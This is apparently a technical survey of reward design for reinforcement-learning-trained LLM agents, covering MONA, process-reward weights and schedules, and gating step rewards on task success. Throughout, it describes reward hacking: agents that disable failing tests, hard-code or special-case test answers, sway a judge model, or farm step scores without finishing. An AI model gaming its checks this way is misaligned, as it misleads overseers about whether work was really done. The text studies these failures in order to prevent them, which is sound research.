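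In the camera environment, the team added random noise to a perfect approval signal. With more noise, the agent had to look more steps ahead to solve the task, and looking further ahead made it more likely to find the hack. Often the agent could still solve the task without cheating if it looked ahead by the right number of steps.

The approval also has to be a prediction. In the loan environment, the team tried basing approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summaries. The hack returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model.

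Some of the most common process rewards would not give the protection that MONA offers if used as immediate credit. Scores from sampled continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd*, measure what happens after a step, so they can reward a step that sets up a hack. The same is true of progress rewards based on another model's chance of success.

Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera environment with classifiers trained to recognise intended and cheating behaviour. In the best run, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. Heath ran most settings only once and trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments.

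### Useful preparation and preparation for cheating

A coding agent might begin by writing a script that reproduces a bug, or by changing the settings so that the failing test no longer runs. Neither action fixes the bug, but both make the tests more likely to pass, so credit from the final result reinforces both. Counting rewards from further in the future can't distinguish the two actions. That requires something else, such as tests the agent can't change or an overseer who understands what each action is for.

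An agent trained on the overseer's judgement won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. The final result in Go is a reliable reward, so crediting a move with what later moves earn is worth the risk. The case for MONA is stronger when an agent can influence how its later work is scored. The team considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

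MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding environment, an agent could write a program that hard-codes the expected answer for each test. Shorter steps make such hacks easier to spot, but they require the overseer to judge more actions.

Most of the agent methods above use short credit only for the process reward. *Dr.Credit*, for example, adds the outcome advantage to every turn, so an early turn that sets up a hack still gets credit when the hack succeeds. MONA instead gives the outcome reward only to the step that earns it.

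A developer can also choose a horizon in between, counting rewards for only a fixed number of steps. In a version of the camera environment where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the view, the agent could be trained with a longer horizon without learning to cheat. Developers rarely know how many steps the shortest hack would take outside such an environment.

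## How much should process rewards weigh, and should the weight fade?

In the few agent experiments that compared several constant process weights, values equivalent to a λ of about 0.2 to 0.6 worked best. But a constant weight can ruin a long training run, because the agent may keep raising its step scores after doing so stops helping it finish tasks. In a study of video-editing agents, fading the weight to zero partway through training avoided most of this damage and beat training on the outcome alone. Most of the gain was on the longest tasks, and the study trained each version only once.

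### What a λ below 1 guarantees

Suppose the outcome reward $R$ is 0 or 1 and the process term $P$, such as the mean step score, lies between 0 and 1. The weighted mixture is

$$G = R + \lambda P$$

When process rewards are averaged over an episode, any weight λ below 1 ranks every success above every failure, however long the episodes are. Summing them instead requires a much smaller λ to get the same ranking.

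The bound covers the worst case, and real episodes usually allow a larger λ. Among the four example episodes, the failed episode C (mean 0.80) would score higher than the successful episode B (mean 0.65) only if λ exceeded 6.7.

The bound changes with the scale of the rewards:

- If the process term runs from −1 to 1, a success can earn as little as 1 − λ and a failure as much as λ, so λ must stay below 0.5.
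- If the outcome gives partial credit, λ must be smaller than the smallest difference between two outcomes that should never swap places. With 20 tests and a reward for the share passed, that difference is 0.05.
- Some developers split a total weight of 1, using $(1 - w)R + wP$. This is equivalent to $\lambda = w/(1 - w)$, so $w$ must stay below 0.5.

### Why an agent can drift towards the easier term

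Ranking episodes correctly doesn't ensure that training prefers the right strategy, because an agent can't choose to succeed. If a strategy succeeds with probability $p$ and has an average process score of $q$, its expected reward is

$$J = p + \lambda q$$

A strategy that lowers the chance of success by $\Delta p$ and raises the process score by $\Delta q$ gets a higher expected reward whenever the process weight $\lambda > \Delta p / \Delta q$.

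Suppose a coding agent can either attempt a fix, which earns an average step score of 0.5, or read files carefully and never submit anything, which earns an average of 0.9. The table uses λ = 0.5.

| Task | Chance that an attempted fix succeeds | Expected reward for attempting a fix | Expected reward for only reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Hard | 5% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

On the hard task, giving up lowers the agent's success rate by only 5 points, so training would favour reading forever, even though every successful fix still earns more than every failure. λ would have to be below 0.125 for attempting a fix to be the better choice on this task.

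Sampling makes the problem worse. With groups of eight attempts per task and a 5% success rate, about 66% of groups contain no success, so the agent can learn only from the process scores. At a 60% success rate, fewer than one group in a thousand has no success.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that a moderate change in weight can have little effect when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. With equal weights, GRPO reduced the share of over-long answers on AIME competition problems from 85.6% to 2.1%, but accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%.

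Under GRPO, lowering the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers by less than half a percentage point. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. In a smaller model's training curves, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. An easy process reward could dominate training in the same way, although the length reward doesn't score individual steps. Liu and colleagues got better results by gating the length reward, so that only correct answers received it.

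### Comparisons of constant weights

*SCRIBE* (2026), which presents a method for training models that use tools, compared four ways of dividing a total weight of 1 between process and outcome rewards. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on two mathematics benchmarks and on BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark.

| Share for the process reward | Equivalent λ | MATH500 | AIME25 | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
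| 0.1 | 0.11 | 92.1 | 51.7 | 33.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 95.8 | 63.3 | 51.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 91.0 | 51.7 | 36.1 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 82.7 | 33.4 | 29.9 |

The largest process-reward share did worst on all three benchmarks. If both rewards run from 0 to 1, it is also the only setting above the bound. But the bound can't explain why BFCL accuracy rises by 18 points between the first two settings and then falls by 15. The table has no outcome-only run and only one result per setting, so some of this sharp peak may be due to chance.

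*CAREAgent* (2026) trains a clinical agent that writes medical orders, with separate rewards for format, reasoning and the answer. With these rewards weighted 1, 3 and 6 respectively, the agent had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 31.75, 23.75 and 31.86 on three datasets. Swapping the weights for reasoning and the answer lowered the scores by 2.18, 0.82 and 4.17 points. Equal weights lowered them by 1.39, 1.01 and 4.00 points. The paper suggests that too much weight on reasoning produces explanations that look coherent but lead to worse answers.

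For search agents, the best weight depended on the model. *OASES* (2026) uses a process reward based on how much the outcome improves from one state to the next. On one question-answering dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model did best with a weight of 0.6 and a 14-billion-parameter model with 0.2. For both, every positive weight tested beat a weight of zero. The larger model may need less help from process rewards because it succeeds more often, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

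A weight that works in one method may not work in another, because normalisation changes how strongly each signal counts.

### The video-editing experiment

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu compared a constant process-reward weight with one that fades to zero. They built 797 tasks from 49 films and their trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 716 tasks from 43 of the films and used the other 81 tasks, from the remaining six films, for validation. The agent had a command line and eight media tools, and could take up to 100 turns.

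| Task type | What the agent does | Validation tasks | Average turns before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | Picks the shots that fit a written brief | 14 | 22.3 |
| Narrative Sequencing | Puts shuffled shots in order | 15 | 15.3 |
| Rough Cut | Chooses where each shot starts and ends | 26 | 21.8 |
| Fine Cut | Adds dialogue, music and transitions, then renders the video | 26 | 87.2 |

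The outcome score runs from 0 to 1. Fixed rules compare the first two kinds of result with the real trailer. A rule and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, together score Rough Cut, and the model alone scores Fine Cut.

A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores each turn three times as −1, 0 or +1, and training uses the average. A turn gets +1 for finding new information relevant to the task, making a verified correction or making an edit that clearly advances the work. Routine file operations get 0, while errors and false claims of having checked something get −1.

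The weight applies to normalised advantages instead of raw rewards:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda \, \frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t + \epsilon}$$

Here $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of attempt $i$, and $r_{i,t}$ is the score of its turn $t$. $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the turn-$t$ scores across all attempts.

The guarantee for λ below 1 doesn't apply to this formula. If two of eight attempts succeeded and the rest scored 0, each failure would have an outcome advantage of about −0.54. A turn in one of those failures that scored 1.5 standard deviations above the average would add 0.75 at λ = 0.5, so training would make that turn more likely even though the attempt failed. This can be the right update for a useful turn, but it also lets the judge's score override the outcome.

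The team trained each version for 50 updates. One version kept λ at 0.5 throughout. The other kept it at 0.5 until update 20, then reduced it according to

$$\lambda_u = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u - 20}{10}\right)^3$$

where $u$ is the number of the update. The weight was 0.36 at update 21, 0.06 at update 25 and zero from update 30 onward, so most of the fading took place within five updates.

These are the average scores over four attempts at each validation task:

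| Training reward | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Outcome + process, constant weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Outcome + process, fading weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

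With a constant process-reward weight, the agent scored lower on Content Selection than it had before training, but higher on Fine Cut than the outcome-only version. With a fading weight, its Fine Cut score rose further, and its other scores returned to about the outcome-only level or higher.

### Inspecting without finishing

The agent's behaviour explains much of the damage. An attempt counts as cut off if it runs out of turns or tokens.

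| Training reward | Turns | Tool calls | Images viewed | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.7 | 61.4 | 32.2 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 84.2 | 0.3% |
| Outcome + process, constant weight | 82.4 | 165.8 | 143.6 | 44.1% |
| Outcome + process, fading weight | 56.9 | 99.5 | 129.8 | 6.2% |

With the constant weight, the agent learned to gather evidence without delivering a result. Its average on Content Selection tasks rose from 22 turns before training to 70. On each of the other task types it averaged about 85 turns, close to the limit of 100. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell.

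The formula credits each turn only for its own score, so unlike a plain sum, it doesn't directly reward extra turns. The scoring rules are a more likely explanation. Looking at another shot can earn +1 for new information, while saving the finished answer may earn 0 as a routine file operation. The judge penalises repetition only in narrow cases, such as when the agent runs exactly the same command and gets matching output on three consecutive turns. An agent that looks at slightly different footage each time avoids the penalty.

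Some inspection was useful, since the outcome-only agent also learned to view many more images than the starting model, without making more tool calls. The process reward kept rewarding inspection even after more of it had stopped helping.

Fading the weight didn't completely undo the habit. The agent still made almost twice as many tool calls as the outcome-only version, and it ran out of budget in 6.2% of attempts instead of 0.3%.

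### Why Fine Cut benefited most

Fine Cut accounts for almost nine tenths of the overall gain over outcome-only training. Zhao, Cao and Hu suggest that its long attempts mix good and bad turns, which an outcome reward can't separate. They had the step judge label every turn in one round of the starting model's attempts, then measured the mixture as

$$\frac{2\min(n_+, n_-)}{n_+ + n_-}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of good and bad turns. The measure is 0 if all the labelled turns are good or all are bad, and 1 if there are equal numbers of each. It averaged 0.65 for Fine Cut and between 0.30 and 0.39 for the other types. This fits the explanation but isn't independent evidence for it, because the labels come from the same judge that provided the process reward.

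The Fine Cut scores also depend entirely on a language model's judgments. Different models judged the steps and the outcomes, but both are Gemini models and may have similar biases. On the two task types scored only by rules, the fading version scored 0.052 higher than the outcome-only version on one and 0.017 lower on the other.

The study also covers only one domain, one base model and one random seed. The four validation attempts measure how much a trained agent's results vary, but not how much they would change if the team trained it again. The team chose the fading window after seeing the constant-weight run fail, and tried only one starting weight. One strength of the comparison between the two process-reward versions is that the fading run started from the constant-weight run's checkpoint at update 20, so any difference between them arose afterwards.

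### Other schedules

*ToolRL* (2025) tested gradual and sudden changes in reward weights for tool calling. One reward checks whether the output has the right format, and another compares the tool names and arguments with a correct answer. In the standard version, the format reward ranges from 0 to 1 and the correctness reward from −3 to 3. The table shows overall accuracy on BFCL, in percent.

| Schedule | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
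|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, correctness counts more | 46.20 | 52.98 | 44.10 |
| Constant, equal maximum for both | 39.47 | 51.76 | 42.47 |
| Sudden change after 30 steps | 38.85 | 50.66 | 41.33 |
| Gradual change throughout training | 45.71 | 53.81 | 46.85 |

The gradual version starts with equal scales and ends with correctness counting three times as much as format. It beat the sudden change on all three models, but the best constant weights on only two. The paper concludes that sudden changes disrupt training. However, the two schedules also differ in how long the rewards stay equal and in their final scales, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the sudden change. Neither schedule removes the format reward completely.

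Moonshot used fading rewards in a much larger model. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model learns to act as an orchestrator, which divides a task among sub-agents working in parallel. Its training reward is

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

The first term scores the task result, the second rewards creating sub-agents, and the third rewards the share of sub-agents that complete their work. Without the second term, the orchestrator tends to do everything itself and never learns how to use parallel work. But that term also encourages it to create sub-agents needlessly. The third term is meant to discourage this, although an orchestrator could still earn it by assigning trivial jobs.

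According to the report, both weights fall to zero during training so that the final model optimises the task result. In its announcement of the model, Kimi calls this "staged reward shaping". Parallel work can continue after the weights reach zero because the training limit counts only the longest branch at each stage, so the orchestrator can still do more within the limit by dividing work sensibly.

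Moonshot doesn't give the starting weights or the shape of the schedule, and it doesn't compare fading with constant weights. It reports that several agents finish up to 4.5 times faster than one, which shows that fading is compatible with a strong result, but not how much fading contributed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review, also concludes that outsiders can't reproduce the method from the published details.

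Some rewards need a weight that rises rather than fades. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to summarise an image as a short list of relations before answering a question. The penalty for long lists starts at zero and rises steadily during a warm-up period, so the model can learn to make a useful list before it has to make a short one. An agent's penalty for extra tool calls could follow the same schedule, since an early penalty might teach it to avoid tools before it has learned what they are for.

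### Weights that adapt during training

A fixed schedule requires the developer to guess when a reward will stop being useful. *JudgePanel* (2026) adjusts the weights from the rewards themselves. For each of its four rewards, it sets a target $\rho_k$ and measures the gap between the target and the current batch average:

$$\delta_k = \rho_k - \bar{R}_k$$

It then increases the weight of rewards far below target and reduces the weight of those close to it. The adaptive weights beat fixed ones in the paper's comparison, but the experiment trained a model to judge answers, not an agent that uses tools.

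This rule would probably have helped the video-editing agent. The process reward was rising and the outcome reward was falling, so the rule would have moved weight towards the outcome. But the developer has to choose the targets, and a bad choice could reverse the effect. If the step judge is so strict that the process reward stays far below its target, the rule will keep raising the process weight. Raising the outcome weight also doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails.

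### Fading, stopping early or a small constant weight

The simplest response to a falling outcome score is to stop training and keep a checkpoint from before the decline, much as PURE's developers reported their best checkpoint instead of their last. But this gives up any further learning. In the video-editing study, the average outcome reward over the last ten training updates was 0.394 with a fading process-reward weight, 0.356 with outcome rewards only, and 0.257 with a constant weight. The published validation scores are for the final checkpoints, so they don't show how much better fading did than stopping the constant-weight run at its best point.

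A small constant weight reduces the incentive to drift but doesn't remove it. In the earlier coding example, with a λ of 0.1, reading forever would still be a better strategy than attempting a fix on any task where fixes succeed less than 4% of the time. Reducing λ can also lose some of the benefit, as in *SCRIBE*, where the smallest weight performed worse than the next smallest.

The video-editing study doesn't show whether the timing of the process reward mattered or only its total amount. The fading schedule applied about as much total weight over the 50 updates as a constant λ of 0.22 would have. A run with that constant weight would help separate the two explanations, but Zhao, Cao and Hu did not include one.

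Fading makes the most sense when step scores reward habits that are useful only up to a point, such as inspecting footage or creating sub-agents. It makes less sense when the process reward measures progress towards the result, as in *OASES*, because an agent then has less to gain from steps that lead nowhere. Fading can also save money, since the developer no longer needs a step judge once the weight reaches zero.

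Fading has to begin while the agent still finishes some tasks. If every attempt in a group runs out of turns and scores zero, removing the process reward leaves no signal to teach the agent to finish. A developer can watch for the process reward rising while the outcome reward stays flat or falls, and for a growing share of attempts that run out of budget. Regular checkpoints also let the developer go back and start fading earlier, as the video-editing team did.

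## Should step rewards count only when the task succeeds?

Step rewards should count only after success if the agent already solves a fair share of its tasks and the outcome check is hard to game. This rule, known as a gate, prevents an agent from earning reward for impressive steps in a failed episode. In experiments on code and mathematics, gated process rewards did better than ungated ones. But a gate also discards all step feedback from failures, so an agent learns nothing from a task it never solves.

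### Four ways to put the outcome first

Let $R$ be the outcome reward, $P$ the process term (here the mean step score) and λ the process weight. A hard gate adds the process term only after complete success:

$$G = R + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[R = 1] \cdot P$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[R = 1]$ equals 1 if the task succeeded and 0 otherwise. A soft gate replaces the indicator with a function $g(R)$, such as the share of tests passed, that rises gradually as the outcome improves. Multiplying the outcome and process rewards gives $R \cdot P$. Strict priority ranks episodes by outcome first and uses the process term only to break ties. A weighted sum produces the same ranking if the process weight λ is small enough.

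The table applies these rules to the four example episodes, with λ = 0.4.

| Episode | Result | Mean step score | Hard gate | Multiplication | Strict priority, $R + \lambda P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 0.80 | 1.32 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| B | Success | 0.65 | 1.26 | 0.65 | 1.26 |
| C | Failure | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| D | Failure | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

When the outcome is 0 or 1, gating the process term is the same as multiplying it by the outcome. Both turn the mean scores into 0.80, 0.65, 0 and 0. The hard gate then adds the outcome itself, which matters when a task succeeds with poor step scores. If B's mean score were 0.05, B would get 1.02 under the hard gate but only 0.05 under multiplication.

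Strict priority still ranks one failure above another. If every attempt at a task resembled C or D, strict priority would make C's behaviour more likely, while under a gate neither kind of attempt would affect training.

Gating and multiplication differ when the outcome reward gives partial credit. Suppose a coding task has 20 tests and an attempt has a mean step score of 0.8.

| Tests passed | Process term with a hard gate | Process term multiplied by the outcome |
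|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The multiplied version gives feedback on near misses, but it can reward a near miss more than a success. At λ = 0.4, an attempt that passes 19 tests with perfect step scores earns 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 1.33, which is more than the successful episode B earns.

### What a gate does inside a group

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, work out how adding and multiplying affect GRPO. They study a score for short answers rather than step scores, but the algebra is the same. If $\mu_R$ and $\mu_P$ are the group averages and $\sigma_{RP}$ is the covariance of $R$ and $P$, the rewards minus their averages are

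$$\text{Added:} \quad (R - \mu_R) + \lambda(P - \mu_P)$$

$$\text{Multiplied:} \quad R(P - \mu_P) + \mu_P(R - \mu_R) - \sigma_{RP}$$

If the process score is added to the outcome reward $R$, a high process score raises the total reward by the same amount whether the episode succeeds or fails. If the two are multiplied, the increase is proportional to $R$, so a complete failure gets no increase.

In experiments, adding the length score quickly shortened answers and lowered the task reward at every weight tested. Multiplying by the length score avoided this, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained that way scored 60.1% on AIME 2024 with 7,923 tokens per answer, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for ordinary GRPO.

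A gate also lets the agent learn from groups in which every attempt succeeds, where outcome-only GRPO provides no signal because all the rewards are equal. But when the attempts are almost equally good, dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate the small differences between them. Suppose eight attempts all succeed, seven with a mean step score of 0.80 and one with 0.65. The eighth attempt then has an advantage of −2.65, whatever the value of λ. Training discourages this success about as strongly as it would discourage the only failure in the group.

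Li, Lou and colleagues drop groups in which every answer gets the maximum reward. They also choose the strength of the length penalty so that a successful answer of average length rarely gets a negative advantage.

### Evidence from code and mathematics

The main experiments with gates, which allow process rewards only when the task succeeds, give each attempt a single process score. So they test whether failed attempts should earn process rewards, but not whether a gate helps assign credit to individual steps.

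*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to reason about a programming problem and then write the code. A larger model wrote a line of reasoning, then improved it or inserted flaws such as a factual error or a missing step, and a reward model learned to prefer the better version. During Qwen's training, the reward model's score for the reasoning, between 0 and 1, counted only if the program passed every test. Each attempt in the right format also earned a reward of 1, whether or not the program worked.

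Across the paper's coding benchmarks, average accuracy was 50.4% before training, 54.9% with outcome and format rewards, and 58.5% with the gated process reward added.

The team then compared three ways of using the process score over the first 500 training steps:

- Adding the score to every attempt's reward did worst. The process score rose to almost 1 within 50 steps, while coding accuracy stagnated.
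- Multiplying the score by the share of tests passed did better, but still worse than the hard gate.
- With the hard gate, the process score rose slowly and accuracy improved steadily.

The reward model's limited accuracy helps explain why the gate mattered, because an agent can exploit the model's many errors. On 219 pairs of good and flawed reasoning that the team had checked by hand, the model chose the better one 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

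Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, ran a similar comparison in mathematics. Their problems have three parts, and the last usually asks for a proof. A language model judges whether the proof is correct by comparing it with a human solution, and rates the reasoning from 1 to 5. With $p$ for that rating, the reward is

$$G = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4 \cdot \min(1,\ p/4) & \text{if the proof is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

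They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 105 problems and tested it on 46 others.

| Rule | Accuracy | Equivalent number of problems solved | Wrong answers with a process score of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 45.65% | 21 | 0% |
| Soft gate | 41.30% | 19 | 18.7% |
| No gate | 39.13% | 18 | 34.2% |

Using the soft gate lowered the score by 4.35 points and removing the gate lowered it by 6.52, but these gaps amount to two and three problems. Three training runs with the hard gate solved 20, 21 and 22 problems, so chance could explain part of the difference. The paper also describes its soft gate only as allowing wrong answers some reward, without giving a formula.

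The 34.2% figure shows how often an ungated reward can encourage a wrong answer. The judge's instructions capped the process score of a wrong answer at 3, so these ratings were middling. They could still have a large effect because each group had only two attempts. If both were wrong, GRPO would strongly reinforce the higher-rated one.

### A search agent that scored higher and answered worse

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a tool-using agent with 4 billion parameters that searched documents to answer questions. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts: the word overlap between its answer and the correct one (F1), a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalties for searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

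Around training step 500, the agent answered 26.8% of test questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. About 88% of its answers were supported by retrieved text, and it made only about one search per question. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected the agent was running out of space and doubled the maximum length, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

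Verma then put the other four parts behind a smooth gate:

$$G = F_1 + F_1 \cdot \sigma(F_1) \cdot (\text{support} - \text{cost} - \text{repetition} - \text{malformed calls})$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, and each term in brackets includes its weight. The bracket is multiplied by 0 when the answer has no overlap with the correct one, by 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and by 0.73 when the answer is perfect. According to Verma, this stopped the hacking.

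The size of the improvement is unclear. Two tests of the final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't resolved the difference. In a later comparison, a version without the gate got worse over time but didn't collapse. Other changes to the training may therefore have prevented the collapse, and the gate may mainly have improved the results.

Verma prefers a smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but policy-gradient training doesn't need a differentiable reward, since it uses the reward only as a number. The stronger argument is that a smooth gate gives some feedback on answers that are almost right.

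The formula also gates the penalties, so an agent with a completely wrong answer loses nothing for repeating the same search ten times. Verma later advises applying penalties for invalid, unsafe and repeated actions in every episode, and gating only rewards for qualities such as efficiency.

### Multiplying the parts of a tool call

Multiplication can also combine process scores with each other. In *ToolRLA*, Liu (2026) trained an agent that helps financial advisers by calling up to 20 tools. The agent's correctness score multiplies three parts: whether every tool name is real (0 or 1), the share of required tools it called, and the accuracy of the parameters. The table compares the product of these parts with their mean for three invented attempts.

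| Attempt | Names | Required tools | Parameters | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right tools, some wrong values | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| One of four required calls missing | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| All required calls, plus a tool that doesn't exist | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 |

Multiplying the scores for each part of a tool call means that good parameters can't make up for naming a tool that doesn't exist. This suits tool calls because one wrong part often makes the whole call useless.

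Liu compared three rewards, starting each run from the same fine-tuned model.

| Reward | Tasks completed | Tool-call errors |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 82% | 21% |
| Parts added | 80% | 22% |
| Parts multiplied | 88% | 15% |

Adding the detailed scores did no better than a plain success-or-failure reward, but multiplying them clearly helped. However, the paper has a single author and gives no error bars for this comparison, and its results come from an internal benchmark of 500 queries that outsiders can't use.

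Liu multiplies only the parts of the correctness score, then adds separate scores for format and efficiency to get the total reward. The efficiency score depends only on the number of steps, so an agent that makes one well-formatted call and stops can earn full marks for format and efficiency without finishing the task.

The same reward gives financial regulations strict priority. A violation subtracts 10 points, while the other scores add up to at most 3. An otherwise perfect episode with a violation thus scores −7, below every episode that follows the rules.

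Liu reports that a penalty of 5 was too small, even though it would also have ranked every violation last. This may be because a strategy that breaks the rules only occasionally can still have a high average reward.

### When every attempt fails

The main objection to gating step rewards on success is that an agent often needs step feedback most in failed episodes. If an agent solves a task 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. With a hard gate and a 0/1 outcome reward, the agent learns nothing from those groups.

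Training also loses some feedback when a group contains a success. All the failures receive the same negative advantage, so training discourages a nearly correct attempt as strongly as a hopeless one. Fan and colleagues note that a program based on sound reasoning may fail only because of a missing import.

One option is to give partial credit for the outcome. A soft gate then counts a small part of the step rewards when an attempt passes some tests. Verma also suggests rewarding progress that a program can verify before the whole task succeeds, such as a form containing the correct values. These rewards need a check on the actual state of the task, because an agent can keep clicking on form fields without filling them in correctly.

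Fan and colleagues also combined their gated process reward with a graded outcome reward. A program earned 1 for passing all tests, −0.3 for failing some, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. After 400 training steps, average accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was 27.1% with both rewards, 25.3% with the original ReCode reward and 24.1% with the graded outcome alone. On the hardest problems, however, accuracy was 6.9% with both rewards and 9.7% with the original ReCode reward.

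A developer can also teach the agent to succeed sometimes before reinforcement learning begins. Liu fine-tuned the agent on 4,200 episodes that had been run and checked in a test environment, which raised task completion from 40% to 68%. The share of attempts with a correctness score above zero was 45% when reinforcement learning started and later rose to 78%. Such a warm-up is especially important when the reward is a product of several scores, because a zero in any one of them makes the whole reward zero.

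Starting with easier tasks has a similar effect. Tu and colleagues gave models the solutions to the first two parts of each problem as hints during training, but not during testing. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 45.65% of the test problems after training with correct hints, compared with 30.43% after training without hints. In three other models, hints from unrelated problems gave no consistent improvement, so the content of the hints seems to have mattered. For a coding agent, a developer could start some training episodes with the faulty file already open.

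### Keeping process scores for failures

PROGRS, the method in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keeps some feedback from failures by centring their process scores, so that failures get no bonus on average. If $S_i$ is the process score of attempt $i$ and $\mu_{\text{fail}}$ is the average over the failures in its group, then

$$\tilde{S}_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if attempt } i \text{ succeeded} \\ S_i - \mu_{\text{fail}} & \text{if it failed} \end{cases}$$

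$$A_i = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda \tilde{S}_i$$

where $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage from the outcome. In the four example episodes, the two failures have mean scores of 0.80 and 0.40, so $\mu_{\text{fail}}$ is 0.60. With λ = 0.4, the advantages are:

| Episode | Outcome advantage | Centred process score | Final advantage | Final advantage without centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
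| A | +1 | 0.80 | +1.32 | +1.32 |
| B | +1 | 0.65 | +1.26 | +1.26 |
| C | −1 | +0.20 | −0.92 | −0.68 |
| D | −1 | −0.20 | −1.08 | −0.84 |

Training still discourages both failures, but it discourages C slightly less than D. If all attempts in a group fail, the outcome advantages are zero and only the centred scores remain. With just C and D in the group, C would get +0.08 and D −0.08. The agent can therefore learn from a task it never solves, but it will learn the wrong thing if C's high scores are mistaken.

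When every attempt succeeds, PROGRS doesn't subtract an average, so all of them get positive advantages as long as their process scores are positive. This avoids punishing a successful attempt for having slightly weaker steps than the others.

In the experiments, a fixed process reward model scored each step. The method reduced the scores where they fluctuated sharply between neighbouring steps, then averaged them. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on 500 MATH problems, averaged over ten runs.

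| Training method | Attempts per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 8 | 68.4% |
| Outcome only | 16 | 69.7% |
| PROGRS | 4 | 74.1% |
| PROGRS | 8 | 74.9% |
| PROGRS without centring | 8 | 67.8% |

Without centring, adding process scores gave no benefit over using the outcome reward alone. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS did best on three of six mathematics benchmarks and did worse than outcome-only training on the other three. The comparison of attempts also leaves out the compute used to run the PRM.

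The paper argues that centring reduces noise without changing the expected update. This would be true if the method subtracted the same number from all attempts, but it subtracts it only from failures. That widens the gap between failure and success, much as a larger outcome weight would. Some of the improvement may come from this wider gap, but the paper doesn't test its effect separately. It also doesn't compare centring with a hard gate, so it's unclear which works better when an agent succeeds often enough to use either.

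### Lucky successes and hacked tests

Gating step rewards on task success does not exclude successes reached through flawed reasoning. Fan and colleagues found that programs based on flawed reasoning sometimes pass their tests, and such a program receives the outcome reward plus whatever process score its reasoning gets. Under Tu and colleagues' formula, a correct answer with the lowest possible process rating still receives 0.7 out of 1.

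With GRPO, multiplying the outcome by the process score lowers a lucky success's advantage only if its group contains another success. Suppose a lucky success has a process score of 0.1 and so earns 0.1, while the other seven attempts in its group fail and earn zero. GRPO gives the lucky success an advantage of +2.65, exactly what it would give a flawless one.

Gating process rewards on task success also doesn't help when the agent hacks the outcome test. A coding agent that special-cases the test inputs passes the tests and collects its process reward as well. The same would have happened in the PURE run that collapsed at step 365, where repetitive answers had begun to pass the answer check.

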